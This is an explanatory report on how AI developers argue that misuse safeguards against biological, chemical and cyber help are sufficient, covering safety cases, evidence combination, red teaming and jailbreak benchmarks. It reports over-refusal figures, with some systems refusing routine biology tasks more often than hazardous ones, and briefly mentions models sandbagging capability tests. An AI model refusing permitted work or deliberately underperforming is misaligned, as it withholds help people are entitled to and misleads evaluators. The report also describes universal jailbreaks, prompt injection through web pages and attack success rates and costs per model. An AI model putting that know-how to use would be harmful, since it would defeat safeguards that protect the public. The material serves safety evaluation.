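# Justifying that AI misuse safeguards are sufficient

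## What misuse safeguards are and what their developer has to show

Misuse safeguards are measures that stop the users of an AI system from getting harmful information or harmful actions out of it. Examples include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, using a filter to check each answer before the user sees it, and closing the accounts of people who keep asking for dangerous help. This definition follows *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, a 2025 paper by the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests the most advanced ("frontier") AI models. Developers rely on these safeguards most when a model could help someone carry out a chemical, biological or cyber attack.

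NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US standards agency, describes safeguards as "often brittle". For example, a model trained to decline harmful requests will often comply once someone rewords them. A developer that wants to release a dangerous model behind safeguards therefore has to explain why it thinks they are good enough. There is no settled standard for this explanation. In biology, the field has no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective, according to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI.

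Suppose a developer wants to offer the public a chat model with enough biological knowledge to help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer has to prevent novices from getting that help. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines a novice as an individual with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000 available. The developer is worried about uplift, which is how much having the AI system increases a malicious actor's chance of causing harm. Uplift depends on what the actor could do without the model, so NIST advises developers to assess a model's risk against the tools that the same actor already has. A new model adds little uplift if an older one would have helped the novice just as much.

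The example resembles a real case. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, judged that its model Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesise a known chemical or biological weapon. It gives only vetted individuals and organisations direct access to Mythos 5.1, and released another model, Claude Fable 5.1, with biological safeguards.

### Three classes of safeguard

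Most safeguards are part of a system rather than the model it uses. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, uses "model" for the trained neural network and "system" for an application built on it, with an interface, safety filters and a particular setting. One model can be used in many systems with different risks. The developer in the example might sell its chat model through a public website, a programming interface for businesses and a special programme for biologists, with different safeguards on each. GovAI therefore recommends that developers report whether safeguards are adequate for each major configuration, rather than once per model.

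The AI Security Institute divides safeguards into three classes. System safeguards prevent attackers who have access to the system from getting harmful behaviour out of it. Access safeguards prevent attackers from accessing the system at all. Maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective over time.

Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer whose protections illustrate all three classes. Its system safeguards are refusal training and a pair of classifiers, automated checkers that read each request and answer and block the harmful ones. Anthropic uses a variant in which, when a classifier detects a risky biology request to its model Fable 5, the system passes the request to Opus 5, a model less capable in biology. To control access, the hypothetical developer verifies its customers' identities, which makes it harder for a banned novice to open a new account. It suspends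 and then bans users who keep making suspicious requests, and reports egregious cases to the authorities.

The hypothetical developer's maintenance safeguards deal with jailbreaks. A jailbreak is an input or technique that makes a model give help its safeguards should block, and a universal jailbreak works on almost any request. Clymer and colleagues define a universal jailbreak more strictly, as a procedure that turns any question into an input that gets the same answer as unrestricted access would. The procedure must be automatic or trivial for a person to carry out. Such a procedure is dangerous because a novice could copy it from a website. The developer therefore pays people who report jailbreaks, buys jailbreaks on black markets when they get cheap enough for a novice to afford, and retrains its model and classifiers on the new examples every 24 hours.

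Other organisations classify safeguards differently. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, has five groups, including measures that remove dangerous knowledge from the model and measures that help society defend itself, such as better screening of DNA orders. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026) sorts five current practices by whether they act on the model, its deployment or the developer's governance. Unlike the Institute's scheme, neither has a separate class for upkeep. That class is useful for judging sufficiency because a developer has to show that its safeguards work at release and will keep working afterwards.

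### Five steps from a policy to a decision

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which summarises the 2025 paper, sets out five steps for a developer to follow. An accompanying template lists concrete questions for the developer to answer as it evaluates its safeguards.

The developer begins by stating its safeguard requirements, which define what the safeguards must prevent. It can draw these from its usage policy, safety framework or public commitments, but it has to word them as demands on the safeguards. A usage policy is a rule for users, and testing the safeguards can't show whether users follow a rule. For example, the Institute takes the policy "users are not allowed to use the model to perform malicious cyber attacks" and turns it into a requirement that the safeguards "must prevent users from being able to" perform such attacks. The Institute adds that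 the statement should ideally also include the threat actors the developer has in mind and any assumptions it makes.

In the running example, the policy might read "users may not seek help with biological weapons". Rewritten in the Institute's manner, the requirement could be:

> Safeguards must prevent a person working alone, with little or no training in biology and less than $30,000, from getting help from the chat model that would materially raise their chance of making a biological weapon. This requirement assumes that the person can reach the model only through the public website and cannot copy its weights.

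A tester can work with this requirement because the description of the novice sets the skill and money that the tester has to match or exceed. The assumption about the website limits what a good result would prove. If a business partner offers the same model without the answer filter, tests on the website are no evidence about the partner's product. The choice of actor can also leave out a danger. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", and a requirement about lone novices does not cover them. NIST's "threat profile" is useful for checking the wording of a requirement. It consists of the malicious task, the actor, how the actor would use the model, and how that use would lead to harm.

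Taken literally, "prevent" in the requirement calls for safeguards that nobody ever gets past, and NIST warns that its recommended practices cannot guarantee that no one will misuse a model. The requirement therefore needs a standard for how much prevention is enough. Clymer and colleagues use a risk threshold. Given its safeguards, the assistant must not raise the expected amount of large-scale harm above a level that the developer has fixed beforehand. "Materially" in the requirement above would need a similar threshold before anyone could say that the chat model had passed.

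The second step is a safeguards plan, in which the developer describes the measures it intends to use in the deployed system, sorted into the three classes. The Institute accepts that some details are commercially sensitive and that not every party needs to see all of them. Its scheme does not cover protection against theft of the model. For the chat model, the assumption about copied weights therefore depends on separate security work, and the requirement is not met if that work fails.

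Third, the developer gathers and documents evidence that the safeguards are effective. Much of it comes from red teaming, which means authorised attempts to get past safeguards to measure how well they hold. The Institute also lists tests on fixed sets of existing prompts, and automatic tests in which AI techniques probe the safeguards. A fixed set of dangerous biology questions shows how often the classifiers catch requests that somebody has already thought of, while a red team shows how long a determined person needs to find one that they miss. Both methods can test a single safeguard or the whole set together. According to the Frontier Model Forum, separate tests locate a weak component precisely, and combined tests can expose failures among parts that work properly in isolation. The Institute considers third parties an important part of this step. They can produce evidence themselves,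 for instance through a bug bounty that pays for reported flaws, or assess the developer's evidence.

The fourth step is a plan for regular reassessment. Safeguards that were robust enough at release may stop being so when new jailbreaks appear, so the Institute recommends that developers retest regularly and improve their methods as best practice develops. Another reason, from Clymer and colleagues, is that the pool of adversaries grows after release, so more people are looking for a way past the safeguards than any red team could supply.

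The fifth step is to decide whether the evidence and the reassessment plan are sufficient. The Institute asks the developer to use all the evidence and the plan to justify the claim that its safeguards meet the stated requirements and "will continue to do so over time". This justification is the sufficiency argument, and it must cover both the present and the future. If the chat model's safeguards did very well in red-teaming but the developer had no reassessment plan, the result would only support a claim about the day of the test. A detailed plan would not make up for poor results, because the safeguards would not yet work. The Institute also sees value in sharing the justification with relevant third parties for review and critique, and in publishing a version, redacted where necessary.

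The Institute's summary of the steps doesn't specify what result is good enough, such as how many hours a red team should need, or how to weigh a good result against a bad one. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a later publication from the AI Security Institute, describes a key challenge in deciding which measures of a safeguard's strength to use and what threshold on those measures corresponds to a given level of risk. Until a developer has an answer, it has to rely on judgement at the fifth step, and it may decide against release. If a developer cannot manage the risk adequately, NIST advises it to consider changing or delaying the deployment. If it does go ahead, NIST suggests a "margin of safety", a buffer between the estimated risk and the real one, which should be larger for harms that are more severe or less certain.

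### Safety cases

A developer can write the sufficiency argument in any form, but most of the literature recommends a safety case, which engineers already use in aviation, rail, defence and nuclear power. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses a British defence standard's definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that makes a compelling, comprehensible and valid case that a system is safe for one application in one environment. The restriction to one application and environment matters for AI systems because developers change them often and sell them in many versions. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) accordingly includes scope, meaning the conditions under which the case holds, as one of the four components of a safety case, alongside objectives, arguments and evidence.

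*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) explains a common notation that separates claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the world. Broad claims rest on narrower ones, down to claims specific enough for evidence to support directly. An argument is the inference that connects one level to the next. In the running example, a broad claim would be that novices cannot get dangerous biological help from the chat model without an effort that would deter nearly all of them. A narrower claim would be that skilled testers needed many weeks to get such help, and the evidence would be the testers' records. The argument connecting the two claims is that the testers can stand in for novices. This is sound only if the testers were at least as able and motivated as the novices would be, so the developer has to state that assumption as a separate claim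 and support it.

Goemans and colleagues also recommend writing down defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim or to doubt that the evidence supports it. For example, a stranger might publish a working jailbreak a month after release. The novice would then need no skill, and the many weeks the testers spent would no longer be evidence of how much effort the novice needs. A safety case does not make a system safe, and Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that some claims in their template could turn out false. But writing the claims down lets a critic find the false ones. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, which introduced the same template, reported that drafting the argument in this form had already revealed concrete disagreements.

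### Why a dangerous model needs a different argument

The developer of a weak model has an easier defence, called an inability argument. It holds, in the words of Goemans and colleagues, that the system cannot do the harmful thing "even absent any safeguards". If the chat model fails every well-made test of the knowledge that weapon-making requires, jailbreaking it won't help a novice make a weapon. Goemans and colleagues call this the simplest and best understood argument of its kind. The AI Security Institute points out that developers make it implicitly whenever they cite capability tests as proof of safety.

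The argument that a model lacks dangerous capabilities weakens as models improve. When test scores approach the level that a developer regards as dangerous, small errors begin to matter: the tests may understate what the model can do in practice, the developer may have set the danger level incorrectly, or the model may be "sandbagging" (deliberately performing below its ability). Above that level, the scores are evidence against the developer's argument. Clymer and colleagues start with a hypothetical developer that has confirmed its model would give meaningful uplift without safeguards. The developer can no longer argue that the model is incapable, so it has to argue that safeguards reduce the actual risk to that of a less capable model.

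Showing that safeguards are sufficient is harder than showing that a model is unable to help with misuse, because a sound finding of inability holds for every user, however patient or clever. Whether safeguards are sufficient depends on how hard people will try to get around them, how many people try, what they tell one another and how quickly the developer responds. All of these can change after release, even if the model doesn't.

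Developers have switched from inability arguments to safeguard arguments without first proving that their models were dangerous. Members of the Frontier Model Forum typically assess capabilities first, and assess safeguards once a model crosses a capability threshold, but in practice doubt about whether a model has crossed the threshold has been enough to trigger the second stage. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that browses websites and runs code for its user, as having high biological and chemical capability and activated the matching safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in a newer model. OpenAI can therefore no longer use the inability argument at the critical level, even though it has not established that the model has those capabilities.

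When a developer can no longer argue that a model is incapable of harm, it usually relies on safeguards, but it has other options. It could try to show that the model will behave well despite its capabilities. It could also point to defences in society at large, such as hardened infrastructure, which the AI Security Institute mentions as an alternative. These defences matter most for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot take other people's copies offline or reach them with bans and daily patches.

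An argument that relies on safeguards usually also includes some claims about what the model cannot do. For example, the Institute says that a developer relying on misuse safeguards must still argue that the model is not capable enough to cause harm intentionally through its own actions. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1 also combines safeguards with claims of inability. Anthropic judged that the model can help people make known weapons, and it relies on safeguards and restricted access to address that risk. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model falls short of replacing the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons.

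## How separate pieces of evidence combine, and how gaps are found

A sufficiency argument usually draws on several sources of evidence, such as red-team results, scores on fixed sets of prompts and records of how people use the system. These sources are complementary if they cover different things or fail for different reasons, and together they then support more than each does alone. For example, tests of the public website and the business interface cover different things. An automatic grader and a biologist reading the same answers cover the same thing, but they are likely to make different mistakes.

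### One success against many failures

Suppose the developer claims that no novice can get dangerous biological help from the chat model within a week. One tester with a novice's skills who gets it in a day would refute the claim, but a hundred failed attempts by other testers would not prove it, because the next tester might succeed. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a similar asymmetry in tests of a model's abilities. A success proves that the model has the ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers did not find the best way to use the model. In one security test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a certain type of software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% over several attempts.

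A tester who gets past the safeguards does not necessarily refute the developer's claim about them. If the developer claims that a skilled tester needs at least ten weeks to get dangerous help, a success after two days would contradict the claim, but a success after thirty weeks would not. The developer should therefore write down, before testing, which results would count against the claim.

Failed attacks can put an upper limit on the success rate if every attempt has the same probability p of getting past the safeguards and the attempts are independent. The probability that all n attempts fail is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who sees n failures and no successes can rule out, at 95% confidence, every value of p that makes this probability less than 5%. The largest remaining value is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 attempts that all fail, the tester can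 put the success rate below about 1%.

Safety engineers use the same reasoning for equipment. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) gives the example of software that must act when a plant gets into a dangerous state. If the software handles 4,603 test demands without a failure, an engineer can be 99% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. This holds only if the test demands are independent and "truly representative" of those in real operation.

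Attackers break both conditions. They search for prompts that the safeguards handle badly, whereas the temperature in a reactor varies regardless of which readings the software handles badly. A test with 300 prompts from a fixed set is evidence about similar prompts, but an attacker can write different ones. An attacker can also keep trying. Even if the success rate really is 1% per attempt, someone who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of getting through at least once.

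Attackers also learn from their failures. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) measured this for a different security problem, in which attackers hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in web pages it reads. With a detector in place, the initial attacks succeeded on 1.37% of 1,024 tasks. When an automatic search revised the attacks, they succeeded on 60.35% of the tasks within 8 attempts and on 84.18% within 64. If each attempt had independently had a 1.37% chance of success, the attacks would have succeeded on only about 10% of the tasks within 8 attempts. The 3/n bound might have been right for the initial attacks, but it would have been badly wrong for attackers who could revise them.

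For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart replace the statistical bound with a comparison between evaluators and attackers. They think failed attacks are informative only if the evaluators are better than the attackers at finding ways to exploit the model. A developer can give its evaluators advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training, but the advantage disappears if attackers steal the weights. They think evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but might not match a state. The same failed attacks are therefore better evidence for a requirement about lone novices than for one about governments.

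The bound also depends on the grader, the person or program that decides whether an attack has succeeded. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) describes an automatic grader that flagged 3 of 1,040 responses and none of the 48 that were successful attacks. It was built to detect toxic language, and most of the successful responses gave harmful instructions in neutral words. A developer that relied on this grader could record no successes however weak its safeguards were. Smaller errors also loosen the bound. If a grader misses 40% of successes, 300 attempts graded as failures count as only about 180, and the limit on the success rate rises from 1% to about 1.7%.

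### Arguments with more than one leg

An engineer who doubts an assumption can add a line of argument that does not need it. This is called a multi-legged argument. Each leg consists of evidence and assumptions that together support the claim at a certain level of confidence. The safety case for the British nuclear power station Sizewell B used two legs to support a claim about how often its protection software would fail. Engineers had built such arguments for years without a formal theory when Bloomfield and Littlewood studied them in *Multi-Legged Arguments* (2003), a later version of which appeared in 2004.

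They start with a single leg. Let α be the doubt about the claim that remains when the leg's assumptions are true, and let p be the probability that the assumptions are false. To be cautious, they treat the claim as false whenever the assumptions are. The total doubt is then at most

> α(1 − p) + p

If α and p are both 10%, the doubt is 19% and the confidence is 81%. More evidence of the same kind reduces α but not p, so even endless successful tests would leave 10% doubt.

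Suppose a second leg has the same values, and r is the probability that the assumptions of both legs are false. If we again err on the side of caution and count two sound legs as no better than one, the doubt is at most α(1 − r) + r. If the two sets of assumptions are independent, r is 1% and confidence rises from 81% to 89.1%. With r at 5%, it rises to 85.5%. With r at 10%, the assumptions of one leg are false whenever those of the other are, and confidence stays at 81%. On these cautious terms, the second leg helps only by reducing the doubt about assumptions. If two sound legs instead made the claim certain, confidence in the independent case would be 97.2%, but Bloomfield and Littlewood regard that as perhaps unrealistically optimistic.

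They also doubt that assumptions are independent in practice. If one assumption turns out to be false, the people who made it probably understand the system less well than they thought, so their other assumptions become less credible too. For example, if a developer discovers that its red team's prompts look nothing like those of real attackers, it should also doubt the fixed set of prompts that the same staff wrote.

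*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) gives a more detailed model of an argument with two legs. One leg is testing, which needs an "oracle", a way of telling whether each output is correct. The other is a mathematical check that the software matches its specification, which is useful only if the specification is correct. Someone who misunderstood what the software was for could get both the oracle and the specification wrong. In one example, each leg alone leaves 12% doubt. The two together leave 4.5%, which is much lower but still above the 1.4% that multiplying the two doubts would give.

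In another of their examples, the second leg, testing, adds almost nothing to the first. Successful testing alone raises confidence from 59% to 71%, but if the mathematical check has already succeeded, it raises confidence only from 67.018% to 67.025%. Nearly all the doubt that remains after the check is about whether the specification is correct. In this example, a wrong specification almost always comes with a wrong oracle, and the tests then cannot detect failures.

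A second piece of evidence can even lower confidence. Littlewood and Wright found a case in which testing alone gives 99.96% confidence and a successful mathematical check then reduces it to 96.7%. Their model assumes that any software passes a check against a wrong specification, so a pass raises the probability that the specification is wrong, in this case from 0.03% to 3.7%. Littlewood and Wright say that some of the example's numbers look unrealistic, and they take no position on whether real experts would reason this way. But the mechanism matters for safeguards. If a red team makes thousands of attempts and the grader records no successes, the developer should consider whether the grader is broken, and can check by mixing some answers that experts know to be dangerous into the grader's queue.

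A second leg is another argument for the same claim, not another claim that also has to be true. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examined part of a safety case about cyber misuse in which several independent claims all had to hold, and concluded that high confidence would be very hard to reach. If an argument needs ten independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the probability that all ten are true is about 60%. The paper suggests that several diverse arguments for the same claim might do better. In the running example, a requirement that covered both the website and the business interface would need evidence for each, and good results on the website would not make up for missing results on the interface.

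None of this gives a developer a number for its own case. Bloomfield and Littlewood call assigning values to the quantities in their formulas a "huge difficulty". *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) has since proposed a method that calculates confidence from the way an argument breaks down its claims. A developer using it must still judge how far the evidence shares assumptions.

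### Dependent evidence and dependent safeguards

An example with invented numbers shows how much a shared assumption can matter. Suppose the safeguards are inadequate, and a developer has two lines of evidence about them, each with a 10% chance of looking favourable anyway. If their errors are independent, both will look favourable 1% of the time.

Now suppose that both lines rely on the same assumption, for instance that one grader recognises dangerous answers. The assumption is wrong 5% of the time, and then both lines are misleading. Otherwise they err independently. If each line is still misleading 10% of the time overall, it must err in about 5.3% of the cases where the assumption holds. The probability that both are misleading is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053², or about 5.3%, which is over five times the 1% the developer would calculate by assuming independence.

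A third line of evidence that uses the same grader would only reduce the 5.3% to about 5.0%, while one that is misleading 10% of the time for unrelated reasons would reduce it to about 0.5%. The developer in the example should therefore spend its money on a test that does not use the grader, such as having biologists read the answers, even if that test is no more accurate than the others.

Safeguards can also fail together, and the arithmetic is similar. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two layers that see the same prompt. If the layers let through fractions p₁ and p₂ of the attacks, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, both let through

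> p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two layers each let through 10%, together they let through 1% if ρ is zero and 5.3% if ρ is 0.474. In the correlated case, the second layer nearly halves what gets through, but a developer who multiplied the two rates would expect a tenfold reduction.

Dependence between safeguards weakens the system, while dependence between pieces of evidence makes the developer's knowledge of the system less reliable. Either can occur without the other. For example, two red teams with different staff, prompts and graders might both find that one jailbreak gets past the model's refusal training and its classifiers. Their findings would be independent evidence that the safeguards share a weakness. Conversely, two classifiers might fail on quite different prompts while every test of them uses the same faulty grader.

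Testing layers one at a time does not show how well they work together. Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three quantities that are easy to confuse. The first is whether an attacker who writes a new prompt for each layer can get the same harmful request past all of them. The second, which is the quantity in the formula, is whether a single prompt gets past two layers. The third is how often an attacker succeeds against the whole system. The developer needs to know the third, and neither of the first two determines it. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's measurements, which used small open models, estimates from layers measured one at a time were too low wherever the comparison was precise enough to tell.

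### A table for finding gaps

An evidence gap is a requirement, actor, route of access, safeguard or period that no evidence covers, or that only weak evidence covers. A developer can look for gaps by listing the combinations that matter and comparing them with its sources of evidence. A small blank version for the chat model might look like this:

| Requirement | Actor | Access route | Safeguards | Period | Fixed prompts | Red team | Bug bounty | Usage records |
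|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No material help with biological weapons | Lone novice | Public website | Refusal training, classifiers | At release | | | | |
| No material help with biological weapons | Lone novice | Public website | Account bans, retraining on new jailbreaks | First six months | | | | |
| No material help with biological weapons | Lone novice | Business interface | Refusal training, classifiers | At release | | | | |
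| No material help with biological weapons | Well-funded group | Biologists' programme | Identity checks | At release | | | | |

In each empty cell, the developer writes what the source tested, on which version and date, and how strong the result is, or "none" if there is no evidence. A row is a gap if every cell is marked "none" or if its only entry is weak. Before release, all the cells for usage records must be marked "none", but the developer can add the date it expects the first data, which links the table to its plan for reassessment.

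The table can also expose gaps in the requirements. The requirement in the running example assumes that the novice uses only the public website, so no requirement covers the last two rows yet. The developer has to either write one or explain why those routes and actors are safe to leave out.

A full table quickly gets too long to test. Two requirements, three actors, three routes, four safeguards and two periods make 144 rows. A developer can merge rows if it has reason to think that a result for one also applies to the others. For example, a website result may apply to the business interface if both use the same model and the same filters. That reason is a new assumption, and the developer should record it beside the merged rows so that somebody rechecks it when a filter changes.

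To grade an entry, the developer can adapt a scale from *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey about AI tools for programmers. The scale matches each kind of evidence to the strongest claim it can support. Selected examples show only that something is possible. A controlled benchmark supports comparisons on that benchmark, and tests in a realistic working environment support claims about the environments sampled. Records of real use over time support claims about the deployment they come from, although rare events remain uncertain. Lin and colleagues advise combining these levels, because a large benchmark can be more precise than a small deployment, but the deployment is closer to reality.

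For many developers, the rows about bans, identity checks and later periods are likely to be the emptiest. GovAI found that current evaluations of biological safeguards largely focus on the model and do not address access controls or monitoring after release. These gaps are one reason a better safeguard score does not establish that a system is safer. If a developer's classifiers catch more of a fixed set of prompts than last year, one kind of entry in the table has improved, but the system may be no safer if novices can get the same help through routes or prompts that the test did not cover.

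### Checking for shared weaknesses

Once the table has entries, the developer should compare the sources that support the same row, because they may share prompts, graders, testers or assumptions.

Two tests that use the same prompts have the same gaps, and even tests with different prompts may measure the same thing. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Koyejo, 2026) analysed 1.9 million responses from 61 model configurations in ten languages. It found that the models refused different types of harm mainly through a shared mechanism, so good refusal scores on weapons, theft and fraud may be closer to one piece of evidence than to three. It is worth testing separately in English and in languages with little training data, because safeguards can be weaker in either, and 22 of the configurations were more vulnerable in English.

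Adding a different kind of prompt to a test can reveal more than adding more prompts of the same kind. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) tested four models with encoded requests. The models' scores were within 0.08 of one another on harmful requests but spread over two-thirds of the possible range on harmless ones. Some models were evidently reacting to how a request looked, which a test with only harmful requests could not detect. This matters to a developer because a model that refuses a dangerous request for looking strange might answer it when it looks ordinary.

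If two tests share a grader, the developer should have another grader check a sample, and should look beyond the overall rate of agreement. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) compared two automatic graders on 400 responses, and they agreed on 361. But most of that agreement was on responses that both labeled safe. One grader labeled 62 responses unsafe and the other labeled 49 unsafe, but only 36 responses were labeled unsafe by both. The unsafe rate was 16% according to the first grader and 12% according to the second, and 19% of responses were labeled unsafe by at least one.

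Red teams can overlap even when they have no members in common. They might have read the same papers, used the same attack software or received the same briefing from the developer. An AI model can also both assist an attack and grade the result. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) acknowledges that the model it used as a final grader had also helped some of the attacks to generate prompts or guide their search. An attack tuned to a model's criteria for success may score higher with that model than with a biologist.

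Shared assumptions are the hardest to find because they often go unstated. It helps to list, under each source of evidence, what would have to be true for a favourable result to be right. If "attackers will write in English", "nobody will publish a working jailbreak" or "the test system has the same filters as the real one" appears under every source, the developer should look for evidence about that assumption. This often takes less work than another round of attacks. For example, an engineer might be able to compare the filters on the test and real systems in an afternoon.

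### When results conflict

Suppose one red team finds nothing in 200 hours and another gets past the safeguards in 20. The developer should first have an expert check whether the answer the second team obtained is dangerous, since *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* points out that graders measure responses against a stated criterion, not their actual capacity to cause harm. If the answer is dangerous, the success counts no matter how many other attempts failed, so the developer should not average the two results. Similarly, according to Littlewood and Wright, the British nuclear industry would not accept a failure in testing, regardless of what an engineer could still infer from the statistics.

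The next step is to compare the set-ups. Lin and colleagues consider two scores directly comparable only if the evaluator has controlled or analysed any differences, including those in the model, tools, number of attempts, grading method and amount of human help. If the successful team had tested a version without the answer filter, the two results would belong in different rows of the table and would not conflict.

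If the set-ups match, the 20-hour result applies to every actor as capable as the second team. The developer should also be less reassured by the first team's failure to find weaknesses elsewhere, because that team missed this one.

Disagreements between graders need a different rule because either grader may be wrong. The cautious rule is to count a disputed response as a success until an expert has read it. The graders disagreed on 39 of the 400 responses compared, which is few enough for people to read.

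A developer will usually respond to a confirmed jailbreak by blocking it. The jailbreak and the earlier failed attacks are then both evidence about the old version. Repeating the same attack on the new version tests only whether the developer blocked that attack, so testers also need time to look for ways around the fix. If the developer still cannot explain why two results differ, it should record the conflict in the safety case as a defeater, next to the claim it puts in doubt.

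## Evidence from tests before release

A developer can test its safeguards before release by sending them a fixed set of dangerous requests, having software generate attacks, or asking people to look for ways to get past the safeguards. Most published figures come from outside groups that tested products already on sale. A developer can run the same tests earlier and with fuller access.

### Fixed prompt sets

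A fixed prompt set is a list of requests that the safeguards should block. The tester sends each request to the system, a grader decides whether the answer contains the harmful help, and the tester reports the percentage of answers that do. The test takes little money or effort to repeat, so a developer can run it on every new version to see whether a change has weakened the refusals.

Requests for testing safeguards are hard to write because many are harmful only if the user states a harmful intention. Without it, they are ordinary questions that a model should answer. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They work with FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that tests the safeguards of leading models. An AI model drafted 180 technical requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. Two experts then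 rated each request on whether it made scientific sense, had much use apart from causing harm, and could be reworded innocently without changing what it asked for. The experts agreed less about chemistry and explosives, possibly because dangerous procedures in those fields resemble industrial ones. Timm and colleagues added another 180 requests that were less technical and more openly harmful.

A prompt set also needs harmless requests, since a system that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, by the biology software company LatchBio, tested AI systems on 61 routine research tasks and 46 tasks that hid a biological hazard in realistic research. Across 16 combinations of model and supporting software, the systems refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. LatchBio's follow-up article,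 *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, adds that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all tended to refuse routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. A developer with results like these could not treat a high refusal rate as evidence that its safeguards detect hazards.

Plain requests also fail to separate strong safeguards from weak ones. Timm and colleagues sent their chemistry and explosives requests to each model without any jailbreak, and every model refused almost all of them. When they added jailbreaks, hundreds of different attacks succeeded against two of the same models. A poor score on plain requests is more informative than a good one, because it means an attacker needs no skill. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes systems with this weakness, which answered some malicious requests directly while blocking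 others of the same kind.

Testers can learn more from a prompt set by running it twice, first plain and then with publicly known jailbreaks. The *jailbreak v0.5 whitepaper* from MLCommons, an industry consortium that produces AI benchmarks, calls the difference between the two scores the "Resilience Gap". If a system gives harmful answers to 2% of plain requests and 30% of the same requests with jailbreaks, the gap is 28 percentage points. The developer should report both scores as well as the gap, because a system that answers every harmful request has a gap of zero.

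Old jailbreaks are worth including in tests before release. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found in *Security Stress Test* that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Attackers with little skill got past the new model's safeguards in 98% to 100% of attempts, whatever kind of harm they asked about. A tester with a list of old jailbreaks could have found this weakness before release.

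The company Gray Swan combines private test requests with jailbreaks that people found in its public competitions. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt gets help with a chemical or biological weapon. It covers 54 models, including three that came out in November 2026:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 1.4% | 2.9% |
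| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These scores are averages, and the same average can describe very different situations. A score of 2.9% could mean that every attack has a 2.9% chance of working on each try, so an attacker would need about 24 independent tries for an even chance of success. It could also mean that 29 attacks in 1,000 always work and the rest never do, so an attacker who learned one of the 29 would succeed every time. The developer can tell which is closer to the truth by repeating each attack and looking at its results separately.

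Scores also go out of date quickly. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reports that scores on BioTIER, a set of biology prompts, change from one day to the next. SecureBio takes this as evidence that developers keep modifying the safeguards around their models. A score without a date and a version is therefore weak evidence even about the product the developer tested.

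### Automated attacks

Software can try far more attacks than a person can write. The simplest design prepares a large batch in advance and sends all of it regardless of the replies. An adaptive attack uses each reply to choose the next attempt, which takes more work per target but is closer to what a determined person does.

Timm and colleagues used the simpler design on models from four developers in June and July 2026. Their software combined known jailbreak techniques at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 from the same techniques. To save money, they first tried each attack on eight requests for each kind of harm. Attacks that worked on at least half of these went on to 24 new requests, and those that again worked on at least half went on to the full 72. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests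 for any one kind of harm, which is a looser definition than that of Clymer and colleagues.

The results for the newest model from each developer differed greatly. The costs in the table are estimates of what an attacker with the same software would spend to find one universal jailbreak by random search. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) gives $14,000 as a statistical lower limit on that cost for the two models that withstood the attacks.

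| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

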